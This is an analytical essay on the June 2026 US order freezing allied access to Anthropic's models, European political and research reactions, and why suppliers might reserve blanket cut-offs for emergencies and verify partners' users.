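Ending hosted access is a very fast remedy. In the June 2026 shutdown, the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with its order, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

But the June order did not penalise America's partners for anything they had done. A threat to cut off access encourages good behaviour only if partners that behave well can expect to keep it. The order gave allies reason to think that their conduct might not affect their access.

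Many European politicians responded to losing access to Anthropic's AI by calling for their own technology. The European Commission's spokesman said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that Europe needed more technological sovereignty. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic* collects reactions from politicians. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a nation that depends on others for AI can be disconnected overnight. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said British hospitals had been piloting the model. Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader, demanded Fable 5 back and called for the Netherlands to develop its own models faster.

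Statements made within days of a shock are weak evidence of what governments will eventually pay for. A more concrete sign is that French and German intelligence agencies were working with European companies by 19 June, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026). But agencies seldom change suppliers in a week, so those arrangements probably began before the order.

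European researchers disagreed about whether Europe could realistically build its own frontier models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted joint investment on the scale of Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Mythos and should secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said the French developer Mistral had "fallen far behind" and that Europe lacked the necessary data centres and power generation.

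The evidence since June mostly supports Röttger on the strongest models. In November Anthropic's Fable 5.2 overtook a Google model at the top of one widely used index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. China is the main alternative supplier but is short of computing power. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, in Tennessee.

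The threat of a cut-off is strongest for the abilities that worry suppliers most, because those are the hardest to replace. Partners can switch to open-weight models for routine office work, but they would struggle to replace OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. PYMNTS reports that the model found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, and that OpenAI offers it only to approved security customers.

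This dependence could mislead a supplier into thinking that cut-offs do it little harm. Partners cannot build data centres and train competitive models in a few months, so they may come back as soon as access resumes while also starting to invest in alternatives. The harm to the supplier would appear only years later, when its threats to cut off access had become less effective. The supplier therefore has good reason to save full cut-offs for emergencies and otherwise suspend only the users who broke the rules. To do that, it must know who its users are before anything goes wrong. Anthropic did not know this well enough in June. A partner that wants protection from another blanket shutdown may have to let the supplier verify the identities of the partner's users.
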